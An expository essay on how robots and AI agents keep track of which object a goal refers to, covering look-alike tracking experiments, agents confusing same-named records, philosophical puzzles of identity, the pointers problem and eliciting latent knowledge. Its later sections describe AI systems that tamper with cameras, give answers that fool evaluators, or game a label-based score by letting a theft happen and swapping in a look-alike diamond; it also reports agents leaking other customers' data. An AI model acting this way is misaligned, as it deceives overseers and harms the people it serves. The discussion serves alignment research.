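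Their later paper, *Multi-target identity management with decentralized optimal sensor scheduling* (2020), separates the choice of target from the control of the sensor. Zhang's dissertation, *Multi-Target Tracking and Identity Management Using Multiple Mobile Sensors*, covers sensors such as drones that actively seek out targets. The 2019 paper supports the method with illustrative numerical examples, so it is still unclear how much the method would help in practice.

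For a goal about one object, minimising total uncertainty can also lead to the wrong scan. Suppose the patient's vial and its look-alike have swapped places with probability 0.1, and a second pair of vials has swapped with probability 0.5. The first pair has 0.47 bits of uncertainty and the second has 1 bit, so a scheduler that minimises the total scans the second pair. But that scan doesn't help a robot that only has to use the patient's vial. With *G* = 1 and *L* = 9, the robot's expected payoff from acting is 0, and scanning the first pair would raise it to 1. The scheduler should therefore choose the scan that most improves the robot's decision.

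### Robots with identical cups and cubes

In several experiments from 2026, robots had to choose among objects that looked the same. The one by Zhang and colleagues is especially informative because it counts wrong choices separately from failed grasps. Besides the two versions described above, they tested a controller that received only the current image and one that compressed everything it had seen into a memory of fixed size. In one variation, an operator pushed the robot's arm toward a wrong cup and let go. In another, the operator revealed the block and hid it again under a different cup. The table gives the number of trials out of 20 in which the robot chose a wrong cup:

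| Condition | Current image only | First and recent frames | All frames | Compressed memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 14 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Arm pushed toward a wrong cup | 20 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Block hidden a second time | 16 | 9 | 12 | 0 |

When the block had been hidden twice, the versions that kept separate frames lifted the first cup whenever they failed. Even the version that kept every frame, and so had all the evidence it needed, acted on outdated frames. In another test, the operator slid two of the cups past each other after hiding the block. The three versions with a memory each succeeded in 17 or 18 of 20 trials, and whenever they failed, they lifted the cup that now stood where the block had originally been.

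Chen, Tan and colleagues tested identity more directly in *Non-Markovian Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Keyframe Chaining* (2026). A mechanical arm swapped two of three identical red cubes, and the robot then had to pick up the one that had started in the middle. In simulation, controllers without a long memory succeeded in 0 to 30 percent of trials. A controller given three past frames at fixed intervals succeeded in 4 to 84 percent, depending on the interval. A controller that learned which moments to remember succeeded in 100 percent. On a real robot, it succeeded in 11 of 20 trials, while two other controllers succeeded in 2 and 3. The failures include both wrong choices and failed grasps, so the success rates don't measure how often the robot mistook one cube for another.

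Stopping is rarer than guessing in these experiments. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent wrote its own control programs, which could return control to the agent in uncertain cases. An operator hid a cube under one of four identical cups and shuffled them, in 12 trials of increasing difficulty. In the third trial, the program assumed that the cube had not moved and chose the wrong cup. In the ninth, the operator dropped the cube into an upright cup and then turned the cup over. The program did not recognise this as a way of hiding the cube, and stopped without moving the robot. The agent added code to detect this, checked it on recordings, and resumed a minute later, choosing the correct cup.

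Other robot studies reveal less about identity. *ActMem* (2026) reports 75 percent success at finding the cup that hid a block. The cups in the "Shell Game Touch" task of *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026) never move after the ball disappears, so the robot only has to remember a place. *World Action Agent* (2026) describes a single failure in which a robot lost track of its target bowl, approached another bowl, and later tried to grasp a ramekin. *MaskHarness-WAM* (2026) identifies look-alikes by position, as in "the third object from the left". Such a description may fit a different object once the robot moves one of them.

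### Software agents and records with the same name

A software agent can confuse similar records, such as those of two customers with the same name. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, tested five language models on 60 office tasks, such as emailing "Alex" when there were several people of that name. The models always chose the right kind of action, but when they had to act, they chose the wrong person, document or event in 24 to 26 percent of runs. Most of these errors came from requests about calendar events and from requests that nobody could have resolved without asking.

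Suresh Babu and Indukuri then allowed the models to act only if the best candidate was likely enough and clearly ahead of the second best. This eliminated wrong choices, but the share of tasks completed fell from 74 to 31.7 percent. If a right act gains 1 and a wrong act loses 9, the average net gain is 0.74 − 9 × 0.26 = −1.6 when the models have to act, and 0.317 with the restriction. The restriction is better whenever the loss from a wrong act is more than about 1.6 times the gain from a right one. It would do better still if users answered the agent's questions and the agent then finished the task. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends this design for agents that work with company databases. The agent pauses, shows the candidates, and continues only after the user has selected one.

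Zhao and colleagues kept the request the same and changed how much the search revealed about a second record. They used 16 kinds of irreversible request and tested 36 earlier agents along with three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra. Agents acted in the following shares of runs:

| Search result | Earlier agents, average | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
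| First of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| First of two, limit stated in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| First of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| First of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

Most of the earlier agents could report the count correctly when asked, yet most of those still acted in at least a quarter of runs. The newest models always opened the second record if the search count included it, and never acted after opening it. If nothing indicated a second record, they acted almost as often as when there was only one.

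No agent could do better in that situation without asking the user. If every lookup gives the same results whether there is one matching record or two, the agent can't distinguish the two cases and must act equally often in both. An instruction to be careful therefore makes it hesitate just as much when there is only one match. In the tests, such an instruction reduced how often most agents acted on a single record by more than 20 percentage points. But when the search showed only the first match, each agent's rates for one and two records stayed within 9 points of each other.

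Zhao and colleagues propose a stricter rule than a probability threshold. Before acting, an agent must have seen that only one record fits or have an answer from the user. Otherwise, it must disclose its doubt while the act can still be undone. This rule doesn't require an accurate probability, which an overconfident agent lacks. But it makes the agent ask the same question whether the chance of a second matching record is one in two or one in a million.

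They also tested 13 earlier agents as customer service agents for an online shop, after adding a second customer with the same name and postal code. The shop's search tool returned only the first match. When this was the wrong customer, agents changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, mostly without questioning whether it was the right one. Two of the newest models made this mistake in about a fifth. When the tool returned both customers, wrong changes fell to about 5 percent. But agents then read both profiles to tell the customers apart, and revealed the other customer's data in 30 to 39 percent of conversations.

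Questions helped only if the answer could distinguish the customers. The two newest models made 14 changes to the wrong account after raising a doubt about it. Ten of these followed an answer that fitted both customers, and none followed an answer that fitted only one. The most effective remedy was to make the search tool require a street address and return an account only if the address matched. With users who knew their address and gave it truthfully, this ruled out changes to the wrong account. Agents then completed 66.5 percent of tasks, compared with 66.0 percent when there was only one customer.

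## Objects that split, merge, are rebuilt or are copied

After an identity swap, one of the two vials is still the patient's, and the label is on the wrong one. Other events can leave no correct answer about which object the goal concerns. Suppose the robot has to keep a patient's blood sample cold, and a technician pours half of it into each of two clean vials, A and B, and throws the old vial away. Even tracking every drop would not determine which vial the robot's goal now applies to.

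The best-known case is Theseus's ship. *The Ship of Theseus* quotes Plutarch's report that the Athenians preserved the ship by replacing its planks as they decayed, and that philosophers disagreed about whether it remained the same ship. Thomas Hobbes made the case harder by imagining that someone kept the old planks and reassembled them in the same order. There would then be two ships, and either could be considered the one Theseus sailed.

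### Why both cannot be the original

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) traces the difficulty to Leibniz's Law: if *x* and *y* are identical, every property of *x* is a property of *y*. Let *o* be the original sample. Then

$$o = A \ \text{ and } \ o = B \quad\Longrightarrow\quad A = B$$

because if *o* is identical to B, and A is the same thing as *o*, then A must be identical to B too. But A can be in the refrigerator while B is on the bench, so they are two things, and at most one of them is the original. (When a tracker fragments a track, one vial also ends up with two labels, but those labels really do name the same thing.) The argument also works in reverse. If a technician pours two patients' samples into one flask, the mixture cannot be identical to both, since the samples were distinct.

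Perfectly duplicating an object raises fewer problems about identity than splitting it. The encyclopedia distinguishes qualitative identity, which is exact resemblance, from numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing. If a machine builds an exact copy of a vial next to it, the original is the one that was there before, even if the two are hard to tell apart afterwards. Whether the copy counts as the original is a puzzle only if the copying destroys the original and leaves the copy as the only candidate.

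One can avoid the contradiction by saying that neither successor is the original, that only one of them is, or that there was more than one object to begin with.

### Continuity under a kind

In *Identity and Spatio-Temporal Continuity*, Wiggins (1967) argued that nobody can trace an object through time without knowing what kind of thing it is. The kind determines how to pick the object out from its surroundings, how to pick it out again later, and which changes it can survive. Tracking "the same vial" is therefore different from tracking "the same sample". Emptying and refilling a vial replaces the sample but not the vial, while the original sample survives being poured into a new vial. Wiggins also distinguished kinds that a thing belongs to for as long as it exists, such as human being, from phases, such as boy. By that standard, a robot that has to protect "this tadpole" should keep protecting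 the animal after it becomes a frog.

Others go further and claim that one object can be the same *f* as another but not the same *g*. The repaired ship would then be the same ship as the original, and the rebuilt one the same collection of planks. Wiggins shows that this conflicts with Leibniz's Law, which says that if *a* and *b* are the same, whatever is true of *a* is true of *b*. Suppose *a* is the same ship as *b*, and *a* is also a collection of planks. Since *a* is the same collection as *a*, *b* must be the same collection as *a* too. A common response is to treat the ship and the planks it is made of as two things. A goal then has to specify which one it is about.

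Wiggins holds that the repaired one of Hobbes's two ships is the original, because it continued to exist as a ship throughout. When an amoeba divides into equal halves, he says that neither new amoeba is the old one. He wants a reason for this beyond avoiding a contradiction, so he looks for something wrong with each new amoeba considered separately. If one half were invisible, we would see half of the amoeba vanish, and he thinks we would not accept what remained as an ordinary continuation of the original.

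This argument is less convincing for things that can lose half of their material. If the technician spills half of the blood, the nurse will still call the rest, in vial A, the patient's sample. Vial A would hold exactly the same blood if the other half had gone into vial B. Wiggins can reply that a proper concept of a kind must never lead from one object to two distinct successors. If "sample" does so, it is too loose to define an individual, and the thing to trace is the blood, which is now divided between the two vials. He says the same about the matter of the amoeba. The reply is consistent, but accepting it means giving up the everyday idea of a sample, under which whether A is still the sample does seem to depend on what happened to the other half.

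### The closest continuer

Robert Nozick accepted that dependence. On his account, as Cooper (2008), in *Nozick, Parfit, and Platonic Glasses*, presents it, a later object is the earlier one if it is its *closest continuer*, as measured by a weighted combination of the kinds of continuity that matter. For a ship, these are arguably its material and its functional structure. To simplify, let the repaired ship score 0 for material and 1 for structure, and the rebuilt ship 1 and 0. If material has weight *w*, the totals are

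$$\text{repaired: } 1-w, \qquad \text{rebuilt: } w$$

Cooper suggests equal weights, which produce a tie, and in a tie the original no longer exists. If the technician pours 5 millilitres into each vial, the original sample also no longer exists. If vial A gets 9 millilitres and vial B gets 1, A is the original.

*Personal Persistence and Post-Mortem Survival* states the main objection, that whether the original survives depends on things we would ordinarily consider irrelevant. After an equal split, A is not the original. If B had smashed during the pouring, A would have been the original, although A itself would be no different. A robot guarding A would need to learn what happened to B, perhaps in another building, to know whether the object its goal refers to still existed.

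A defender can reply that an object can stop being the closest continuer without changing, just as someone can stop being the tallest person in a room. Nozick also answers the objection that A would then have been a different object from the one it is. He treats the competitors as short stretches of an object's history, each a candidate to be the next stretch of the original's. But then the new sample in A would never have existed if B had smashed, which is about as strange. Nozick also considered a version that favours the longer-lived candidate. A robot could not apply that rule at the time of the split, because the answer depends on the future.

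### Two objects from the start

David Lewis held that objects have parts in time as well as in space. Two objects can share temporal parts, just as two roads can share a stretch. Two samples poured from the same vial can therefore share all their temporal parts up to the pouring and none afterwards. On this account, the old vial held two samples all along, so no sample became two. The two ships of Theseus similarly form a Y, in which each ship consists of the stem and one branch.

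Sider (1996), in *All the World's a Stage*, raises the obvious objection for the case of people. If a man who will later divide sits alone in a room, Lewis has to say that two people are there. Sider asks why they don't weigh 300 pounds together if each weighs 150. Lewis can answer that they overlap completely, so there is only one body's worth of matter. Lewis also says that we don't always count by identity. Someone who has to cross two roads where they run together can correctly say that there is one road to cross. Sider denies that this is really counting.

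Sider's alternative keeps the temporal parts but identifies the person, or the vial, with a single momentary stage. That stage "will be" something if a suitably related later stage is that thing. So before the pouring there is one sample, which will be A and will also be B. It does not follow that A is B, just as "it may rain and it may stay dry" does not mean that it may do both at once. Sider acknowledges that counting objects over a period of time is harder on this view, because every moment brings new stages.

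For goals, the most useful part of this debate concerns what anyone can want before a split. In Lewis (1983), *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, two people share a body until it divides. One dies soon afterwards and the other lives for many years. Derek Parfit had objected that the first one wanted to survive and did not. Lewis replies that the two shared every thought before the division, so neither could have wanted survival for himself alone. They could share only a plural desire, which has two forms:

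- weak: let at least one of us survive;
- strong: let all of us survive.

His example is an insurance scheme from a novel by Justin Leiber, which records the customer's mind from time to time and plays the latest recording into a new body if the customer dies in an accident. The scheme satisfies the weak desire but not the strong one.

Sider answers that what matters to people does not depend on what they are able to want. For example, someone in a coma has a stake in whether they are tortured next year. This is a good answer for people, but it does not help with a robot's goal, which has no content beyond what somebody specified. If the nurse said "the patient's sample" before anyone planned to divide it, nothing in the instruction favours A over B.

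### How cell trackers settle the question

Biologists who film growing tissue see cells divide all the time, and their software needs a rule. *Deep Temporal Sequence Classification and Mathematical Modeling for Cell Tracking* (2024) gives each cell a record with its first frame, its last frame, its positions and the label of its parent, with 0 for a cell that did not come from a division. Leaving out the positions, the records for one division might be:

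| Label | First frame | Last frame | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 41 | 90 | 1 |
| 3 | 41 | 75 | 1 |

When a cell divides, its track ends and each daughter starts a new one. This agrees with Wiggins about the amoeba, but as a record-keeping convention. Links between parents and daughters let a biologist still find all the descendants of one cell. *An optimized live imaging and multiple cell layer growth analysis approach*, for example, uses such links to connect one plant cell to two daughters after 24 hours and to four descendants after 48.

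A different purpose can call for a different rule. *CHOTA* (2024) proposes a score for cell trackers that counts both daughters as part of the parent's trajectory, but not as part of each other's. This relation is useful for checking whether a tracker has the family tree right, but it cannot be identity because, by the argument about A and B, the sisters would then be one cell.

The conventions also differ in what they allow. In *Learning to Track Cells from Sparse Annotations in 3D Time-Lapse Microscopy* (2026), a cell can continue as one cell or divide into two, but no cell can have two parents. ImageJ's tracking tool TrackMate allows tracks to merge, but the file format of the Cell Tracking Challenge, a standard benchmark, does not, according to ImageJ's documentation. Another program, pcnaDeep, converts gaps in a cell's track into parent–daughter links. A parent with only one daughter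 may therefore be a single cell missing from a few frames, or a cell that divided but whose other daughter the software missed. A robot that treated every such link as a division could drop its goal because of a brief gap.

Once there is a rule for divisions, a tracker can be right or wrong about them. *CELLECT*, for instance, counts missed and false divisions separately from identity switches in recordings of worm embryos.

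### What the robot would do

These philosophers and biologists don't discuss robots' goals, but each rule implies something for the robot with the divided sample:

| Rule | After an equal split | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity under a kind | Neither vial holds the original sample | Drops the goal, or protects both if the goal was about the blood |
| Closest continuer | A tie, so the original is gone | Drops the goal (after an unequal split, protects the larger portion) |
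| Temporal parts, weak goal | There were two samples all along | Protects at least one |
| Temporal parts, strong goal | There were two samples all along | Protects both |
| Momentary stages | The sample "will be" A and "will be" B | Protects both, if each successor matters |
| New labels, parent links ignored | The old label has ended | Drops the goal |
| New labels, parent links followed | The old label has two daughters | Protects both, and any later portions |

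The choice between the weak and strong goals also affects what the robot does before a split. Suppose each vial has a 90 percent chance of staying cold, independently of the others. An undivided sample then stays cold with probability 0.9. After a split into two vials, the weak goal, which requires at least one to stay cold, succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. The strong goal, which requires both to stay cold, succeeds with probability 0.9² = 0.81. A robot with the weak goal therefore has a reason to divide the sample, and one with the strong goal has a reason to stop the technician from dividing it.

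If the goal ends with the original, how the robot treats splitting depends on how it scores that ending. If the ending counts as failure, pouring the sample into two vials is as bad as pouring it down the sink. McGinn argues in *Bodily Identity* that, at least for a living body, being split is better than being destroyed, even if no later body is identical to the first. If the ending instead releases the robot from its duty without penalty, the robot can easily get rid of the task by dividing the sample.

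Following every parent link has a practical limit. If a cell and all its descendants keep dividing, there are 1,024 cells after ten rounds, and a robot told to protect "this cell" may not have room for them all.

The reason for the goal usually indicates which rule to use. If the laboratory needs blood for one small test, one cold vial is enough. If the blood is evidence and both sides in a trial need a portion, the robot should protect both vials.

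### When more evidence does not help

After a possible swap, a complete recording of the encounter would show which vial is the patient's. Similarly, if a thief has replaced a diamond with a flawless fake, the real one is still somewhere. In both cases a fact is unknown, and evidence can reveal it. A complete recording of the pouring, however, would not help, because the robot already knows all the relevant facts. It lacks a rule for deciding what "the patient's sample" refers to.

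A belief matrix cannot record this difference, because it assumes that each identity is on exactly one track. The robot would have to enter 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B, as if only one of them were the original. With the payoffs used earlier for the patient's drip (a gain of 1 for the right vial and a loss of 9 for the wrong one), a perfect test would appear to be worth 1. But a DNA test would match both vials, and no other test would do better. The robot should record the split as a split and ask the nurse what she wants done with the two portions. The two problems can occur together. If the robot did not see how much blood went into each vial, it can measure the amounts first, and it needs a rule only after that.

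Philosophers disagree about whether identity itself can be indeterminate or only our words for things. Gareth Evans and Nathan Salmon argued for the second view. Suppose it is indeterminate whether *a* is *b*. It is determinate that *a* is *a*, so *a* has the property of being determinately identical to *a*, which *b* lacks. By Leibniz's Law, *a* and *b* are therefore two different things. Defenders of indeterminate identity reply, among other things, that the argument shows that *a* is not *b*, but not that this is determinate. If Evans and Salmon are right, the vagueness is in the phrase "the patient's sample", and the nurse can remove it by saying what she meant. Even if they are wrong, she can still decide which vials to keep cold.

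### Following a person

Bullot and Rysiew offer a psychological counterpart to Wiggins's claim that tracing depends on the kind of thing being traced. They argue that how people track someone depends on what they take that person to be. If a surgeon put the two halves of someone's brain into two new bodies, an observer would have to decide what counts as the same person before trying to follow anyone.

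Bullot and Rysiew hold that a person continues to exist only as long as a particular living body does. They say that following that body requires its properties as an object, such as a continuous path and parts that stay together, and its properties as an agent, such as its way of walking, face, voice, beliefs and desires. They reject both the idea that tracking people has nothing to do with tracking objects and the idea that a person is just one more moving object. The first idea would suit someone who believes in souls, but even believers have to follow the body because nobody can see a soul.

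They cite experiments in which people recognised a human walker from the movement of the joints alone, or judged from the paths of two dots whether one was chasing the other. They also point out that consistently irrational behaviour can make us doubt that we are dealing with one agent, even when we can easily follow the body. In Capgras syndrome, patients believe that substitutes have replaced their relatives, even though the relatives look the same.

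The argument has two weak points. Bullot and Rysiew assume the link between a person and a living body without defending it, and anyone who thinks that memory and character make someone the same person would reject it. Also, much of their evidence shows how people recognise that something is an agent, or what it is trying to do, rather than which agent it is. For example, observers can tell men from women by their walk, but this only narrows down who the person might be.

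A person's face, voice and knowledge can help identify them. If the robot loses track of both the patient and the vial, it can ask the patient for a name and date of birth, but it needs a serial number or an unbroken track to identify the vial.

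## How an agent's world model points to an object

The robot got its label when a nurse pointed at a vial that had an entry in the tracker. More capable agents learn their own models of the world, and nobody knows beforehand which part of such a model will represent the vial, or whether any part will. Whoever gives the agent a goal then has to tie the goal to a structure they have never seen.

### The pointers problem

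In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth observes that people mostly care about things they never perceive directly, such as trees, cars and other people, which they infer from light and sound. Statisticians call such inferred quantities *latent variables*. For example, someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. The hope is about that person's actual life, so a convincing lie would not fulfil it.

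But the latent variable is part of the person's model, and the world may contain nothing that matches it. For example, people can care about the happiness of ghosts. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a given model, and what "correspond" means. This problem makes it hard for an AI system to help someone. If the system adopts that person's model, it may predict badly, but if it uses its own, the things the person cares about may not be defined in it.

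Watching what people do does not solve the problem, because their behaviour depends only on their estimates. A nurse who picks up a look-alike by mistake moves the same way as one who wants it.

### Matching a description to a learned model

An agent with one of Hibbard's model-based utility functions evaluates its learned model, after matching the goal's specification to some structure there. Let *q* be the model that best explains the agent's history *h* of actions and observations, and let *z* be one possible history of the model's hidden states. The agent averages the utility over everything that may have been going on unobserved:

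$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

Here *u<sub>q</sub>* is the utility according to the matched specification, which might be "John Smith is healthy".

Hibbard describes a world with three on-off variables. The agent observes two of them, and its goal is to set a switch to the same value as "the environment variable that is not observed". It can also overwrite its own observations with any values, but Hibbard proves that it will not. The third variable always copies the value that the first had one step earlier, so an agent that keeps observing the first can work out the third exactly. An agent that overwrites its observations has to extrapolate, and since the first variable has a 1 percent chance of flipping at each step, its guesses drift toward chance, as a label does after repeated encounters. In general, an agent with this kind of goal gains from better estimates, which would also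 give the robot a reason to scan a serial number.

The proof applies once the specification has found its variable. Hibbard notes that several variables may fit it, and treats the specification as an assumption that the designer has to get right. With look-alikes, no amount of care in the matching software will help. Suppose that exchanging two entries *a* and *b* leaves the model *M*, including its record of the past, exactly as it was, and that the specification fits both equally well. Let σ be the exchange and *F* the matching rule. Then

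$$F(M)=F(\sigma(M))=\sigma(F(M))$$

The first equality holds because the exchange does not change *M*. The second holds because a rule that ignores arbitrary names must exchange the entries in its output when they are exchanged in *M*. The rule therefore cannot select *a* alone, because *a* would then have to equal *b*. It can return both entries, return neither, or pick one at random. Taking whichever entry comes first in memory forces an answer, but that is also a guess.

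Adding detail to a description helps only if the detail distinguishes the two entries. For example, "the vial that the nurse touched at nine" distinguishes two vials if the model has tracked both since nine, because it then has a different history recorded for each.

Hibbard expects bindings to change as an agent continues to learn. This is reasonable for "humans" or "pollution", where a better model should give a better match, but it is risky for one vial among look-alikes. An agent that matches the specification again after every update may switch vials even though nothing on the tray has moved.

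### When the agent replaces its model

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, from a website about AI alignment, describes an agent meant to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. Its programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, so they define diamond as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, and the agent's model represents every carbon atom by the number 6. Then the agent discovers nuclear physics, and its new model contains no 6s. The sensible response would be to redefine carbon as a nucleus with six protons, which the article calls *utility rebinding*, but it says no formula for doing this is known. An agent that could only consider universes of simple atoms would instead conclude that its universe was a simulation running on a giant computer made of such atoms, and try to make diamonds outside the simulation.

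Long before an agent discovers new physics, it is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds, and then too the old definition no longer matches anything in its model. Rebinding the goal to the new representation can also require a decision that the original goal left open, such as whether the heavier carbon-14 counts as carbon.

A procedure for small models comes from de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. Each model has a finite list of hidden states, a table *T<sup>x</sup>* of the transitions that action *x* causes, and a table *A* of what the agent senses in each state. The old model has the subscript 0 and the new one the subscript 1. The procedure looks for a map φ from new states to old ones, and gives each new state the utility of the old state it maps to:

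$$U_1(s)=U_0(\varphi(s))$$

If φ spreads a new state over several old ones, the agent takes the average. To find φ, de Blanc also introduces a map ψ in the other direction and requires that each model be able to simulate the other. The agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, take an action there, translate the result back, and get what the new model predicts. With *D* for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over all starting states, the best pair of maps minimises

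$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\Vert\,\psi T_0^x\varphi)+D(A_1\,\Vert\,A_0\varphi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\Vert\,\varphi T_1^x\psi)+D(A_0\,\Vert\,A_1\psi)$$

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares and then learns that there are five. It can sense whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between, and its goal is to stand at the right end. The best map from ten runs of a search program matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and split the new middle square almost evenly between the two old inner squares. This map preserved the goal, with a utility of 1 for the right end and 0 elsewhere. A goal of standing on the second square would have become less precise, with a utility of 1 for the second square and about 0.5 for the third.

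### The same method with two look-alikes

No two squares of that corridor are interchangeable, because the agent can sense which end it has reached. The following test, which is not in de Blanc's paper, uses two interchangeable vials.

One vial is on the left of a tray and the other on the right. The old model has two states, one with the patient's vial on the left and one with it on the right. The robot can wait or exchange the vials, and the camera image is the same in both states. The goal is to have the patient's vial on the left. The new model represents vials in a different way and calls them "first" and "second". It also has two states, the same two actions and a single image, so the tables for both models are

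$$T^{\text{wait}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad T^{\text{exchange}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Map between the models | Total mismatch | Goal in the new model |
|---|---|---|
| The first vial is the patient's | 0 bits | First vial on the left |
| The second vial is the patient's | 0 bits | Second vial on the left |
| Half and half, in both directions | 8 bits | None: both states have utility 0.5 |

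Two opposite translations fit perfectly, and a search from random starting points is equally likely to end at either. Only the half-and-half map expresses the robot's uncertainty, but it scores worst because it cannot predict the result of any action. It loses one bit for each combination of the two actions, two starting states and two directions. De Blanc's criterion therefore favours a definite translation that is wrong half the time, and the robot would be certain of it, like a particle filter that has lost one of its peaks.

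This follows from de Blanc's initial requirement that the map should depend on the structure of the models, not on the names of the states. The requirement is harmless for a goal about a kind of object, because "some vial on the left" has the same utility under both maps.

The procedure works if the models include a way to tell the vials apart. Suppose each model has a scanner that identifies the vial on the left correctly 90 percent of the time. The correct map still has a mismatch of 0, but the reversed map's mismatch rises to about 10 bits. The robot could also use its beliefs at the moment it changes models, which de Blanc's criterion ignores. If the old model has the patient's vial on the left and the new one has the first vial on the left, then the first vial is the patient's. This is data association again, but it matches entries between two models instead of matching sightings to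 tracks, and it can't be more reliable than the old track.

### Pointing with examples

People can show the agent examples instead of writing a specification. In Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, the task is to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person places objects in front of the agent's webcam, and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. The strawberry causes an image, the image causes her belief, and her belief causes the button press. The two people are trying to point to the strawberry, but the agent receives the button press as its label.

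Concepts from later in this chain fit the examples better. Suppose the second person slips on a banana peel and presses the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. The concept "whatever gets the button pressed" fits that example, but "strawberry" doesn't. If 1,000 examples include ten such accidents, "strawberry" fits 990 of the examples and the button concept fits all 1,000. An agent that understands people and buttons well enough to learn the button concept could fulfil its goal with a plastic strawberry, or with a small robot that runs over and presses the button. The agent can't find out by experiment which concept its teachers meant, because pressing the button always confirms the button concept.

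Arbital discusses some remedies. The agent could stay close to the positive examples, even buying the same brand from the same supermarket, or it could describe the rival concepts and ask people which one they meant.

A goal about one particular strawberry adds a difficulty that Arbital does not discuss. Every picture of that strawberry also fits the description "a strawberry that looks like this one", so positive examples alone can't show the agent whether the goal is about the individual or about any strawberry that looks like it. The teacher has to include look-alikes as negative examples, and these help only if the agent has evidence that distinguishes them from the original.

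### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. A learned predictor takes a camera's recent images and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video people would rate highly. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and such a plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera while the video still looked fine.

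To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a "reporter" that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. People can check its answers only in simple cases, where two different kinds of reporter give the same answers. The *direct translator* converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. The *human simulator* computes what a person would believe after watching the video, so it reports that the diamond is safe whenever the video is convincing.

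*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that feedback on behaviour cannot rule out an agent that simulates the evaluator. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, a method that treats all equally capable agents alike may produce such an agent, provided the evaluator would be wrong in some situation outside the training data. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and the agent can learn their pattern, then every agent that performs optimally in all conditions simulates the evaluator.

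Friedl and colleagues' theorems assume that the developers and the agent share one list of uniquely named variables, and that each question refers to exactly one variable. They leave mismatched models and problems of reference to future work. Their results therefore cover an agent that may answer dishonestly about the diamond, but not an honest agent that has the wrong diamond in mind.

An example from Christiano and colleagues shows how that could happen. The human's model has an entry for where the diamond is, and the predictor's model has one for what is at each point in space. The direct translator searches those points until it finds the diamond. If the predictor's entries record only the kind of object at each point, the translator would give the same answer if another real diamond were on the pedestal instead. To answer about the owner's diamond, the reporter would have to trace the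 diamond on the pedestal back to when the owner put it there.

Three failures therefore need separating. In each, the camera shows a diamond on the pedestal:

| Failure | Honest answer to "Is there a diamond on the pedestal?" | Honest answer to "Is the owner's diamond on the pedestal?" |
|---|---|---|
| The plan fakes the image, and the pedestal is empty | No | No |
| The plan substitutes another real diamond, and the model records the exchange | Yes | No |
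| Another real diamond is there, and the label "owner's diamond" has moved to it | Yes | Yes, wrongly |

The first failure comes from a goal about pictures. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* calls for a learning method that would avoid this failure by forming goals about the causes of an image, even when the agent could easily fake the image. An honest reporter would also reveal the failure. In the second case, honesty is enough only if somebody asks about the individual stone. A glass fake is easier to catch, because an honest reporter would already answer "no" to the first question. In the third case, the model is wrong, so questioning it further will not help. The owner needs separate evidence, such as a physical mark on the stone or an independent record of its path.

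### Why planning makes label errors worse

Label errors in a tracker happen by accident, and even if the tracker can't tell two look-alikes apart, the robot still ends up with the right one half the time. A planning agent can do much worse, because it looks for plans with high scores and some label errors raise the score. The following example extends Christiano and colleagues' SmartVault to labels, which they do not discuss.

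Suppose the vault's agent scores each plan by the probability that the object its tracker labels "owner's diamond" will be on the pedestal at the end of the night. A thief is coming, with a 90 percent chance of stealing the diamond if the agent does nothing and a 10 percent chance if it guards the vault. The agent also has a supply of similar diamonds. If it puts one in the empty spot soon after a theft, there is a 95 percent chance that the tracker will mistakenly give it the old diamond's label.

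| Plan | Label ends on the pedestal | Owner's diamond ends on the pedestal |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Guard | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Don't guard, but replace a stolen diamond | 0.955 | 0.10 |
| Guard, and replace a stolen diamond | 0.995 | 0.90 |

If guarding doesn't lower the score, the agent guards the diamond and replaces it if it is stolen. But guarding adds only 0.04 to the score when the agent has spare diamonds, compared with 0.80 when it has none. If the energy used for guarding lowers the score by 0.05, the highest-scoring plan is to let the thief in. The owner then keeps the original diamond 10 percent of the time, far less often than if the agent had chosen between two look-alikes by coin toss and guarded that one properly.

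A search can find such a plan even if nobody designed it. Suppose one plan in 1,000 moves the label, and these plans score higher than all others. The best of 100 random plans then moves the label about 10 percent of the time, the best of 1,000 does so 63 percent of the time, and the best of 10,000 almost always does. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* makes the general point with Goodhart's law, which it takes to mean that an approximate value function is almost never good enough once something optimises it.

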